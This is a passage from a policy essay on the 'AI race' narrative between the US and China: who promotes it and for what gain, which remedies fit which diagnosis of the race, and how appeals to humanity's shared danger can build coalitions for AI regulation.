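Warnings about the language of an AI race appeared soon after the language itself. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation would "become the ruler of the world." *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argued that describing AI development as a race could, like an actual race, encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. It also explored descriptions that would foster cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the idea of an AI arms race misjudged the risks and introduced new ones.

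Arbel and Tokson explain how the race story could become self-fulfilling. One government believes it is in a race and invests heavily in AI. Its rival takes this as a sign of aggressive intent and invests too, which confirms the first government's belief. This is Jervis's security dilemma, except that it can start with a mistaken belief about the rival. The story can also weaken people who favour restraint. The American AI Action Plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

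Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took the argument further in a later chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Some evidence supports this. According to Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and Beijing has not centralized the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

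Many of the people who spread the story had something to gain from it:

- In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
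- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI."
- Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to win, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to justify giving up rules at home. Safety can be given up too. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, arguing that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

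The story of a race can be true even if people profit from telling it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. American labs also compete with each other for customers and investors, and would do so even if nobody mentioned China. Talk of a race with China has probably done more to keep governments from regulating the labs than to speed them up.

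The claim that all humanity is trapped in the AI race carries a similar risk, although the people who make it usually want to slow down. If a lab's leaders hear that nobody can stop, they may feel certain that their rivals won't. In a trust game, that belief could persuade them to race when they would otherwise have held back.

### Remedies and what happens if the diagnosis is wrong

Each explanation of the race suggests a different remedy, and a remedy that suits one cause may be useless or harmful if the cause is something else.

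| Diagnosis | Remedy | What goes wrong if the diagnosis is false |
|---|---|---|
| Labs are trapped | A common rule, with checks on whether labs obey it | Labs that gain from the race delay the rule, weaken it or write it to suit themselves |
| Labs would pace but distrust each other | Assurance, such as inspections and shared figures | Labs in a prisoner's dilemma keep racing, and use the figures to see how far ahead they are |
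| Racers misjudge the danger | Evidence, such as safety tests and reports of accidents | Racers who already know the danger carry on, and governments lose time waiting for more proof |
| Racers gain while outsiders bear the risk | Liability for harm, or a law that compels labs to slow down | If the labs are trapped by foreign rivals, one country's law slows its own labs and may leave the race to others |
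| Rival states want different things | Bargaining over specific dangers | A government pays for restraint that its rival would have shown anyway, or delays rules at home until it has a treaty |

The two-lab example gives some idea of which remedies work even when the race has been misdiagnosed. Inspections alone can stop the race when L is 400, but not when it is 100 or 20. An enforceable pact that both labs have to accept works at 400 and 100 but fails at 20, because the labs prefer to race. A government-imposed limit on both labs works at all three values. A government that doesn't know which game the labs are playing therefore has good reason to prefer compulsion to voluntary measures such as the White House Accord.

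A compulsory slowdown has its own weaknesses. If fast development would serve most people, the slowdown would be a mistake that no lab could correct, and people would die waiting for a cure. The government imposing it would also need authority over every important racer, which no government has. That government may be racing too, which would give it little reason to impose the limit.

A state could make labs liable for every hacked hospital and still do little to deter them from risking everyone's lives, because limited liability caps what their owners can lose.

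Agreements between states depend heavily on verification. Rendall and colleagues ask whether inspectors could detect a secret programme and whether governments would let them look closely enough. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a limit on large data centres might not work permanently. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a group of experts argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. One of their alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. Countries outside the cartel might reasonably fear that its members would also use it to protect their lead.

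Rivals who can't agree to limit research might still agree to wait before using its results. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites the view that mistakes are most likely just after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking a target or advising commanders during a crisis. Intense competition tempts states to deploy a system before this "break-in period" ends. Each side would give up less by promising to test new military systems for a fixed time than by promising to stop developing them, though the promise would be just as hard to check.

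Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if every other agreement failed, because it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. The research would help whether the two governments were frightened, greedy or mistaken about the danger. It would not help truck drivers who lose their jobs, and it could backfire if governments felt safe enough to go faster.

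### What an appeal to a shared fate can do

Despite its faults, the claim that humanity is endangering itself can unite people who would not sign an accusation against AI companies. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) distinguish three groups in the debate: people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want to accelerate AI, and scholars who emphasise the harm it already does to disadvantaged groups. A statement that AI companies endanger the public for profit would appeal mainly to the third group and to some of the first. A warning about extinction can also attract people inside the companies. In 2023, researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter of July 2026, which 1,171 employees signed, would probably have drawn far fewer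 signatures if it had accused their employers of profiting by endangering others.

Enemies can use this language too. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They could not have agreed on a statement about whose fault the arms race was, but this one didn't require either of them to admit that his own country was to blame. Their treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed two years later, though the declaration can't be credited with it.

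Such coalitions are easiest to hold together when nobody has to give anything up. The 2023 statement set a priority but no limit, and the July letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down without saying who should use them. Once a law limits the pace of AI development, some signatories will lose money and others won't, and an appeal to humanity gives them no way to divide the losses. Campaigners can cite the shared danger as the reason for a rule and still name the companies that must obey it, the officials who must enforce it and the people it should protect.
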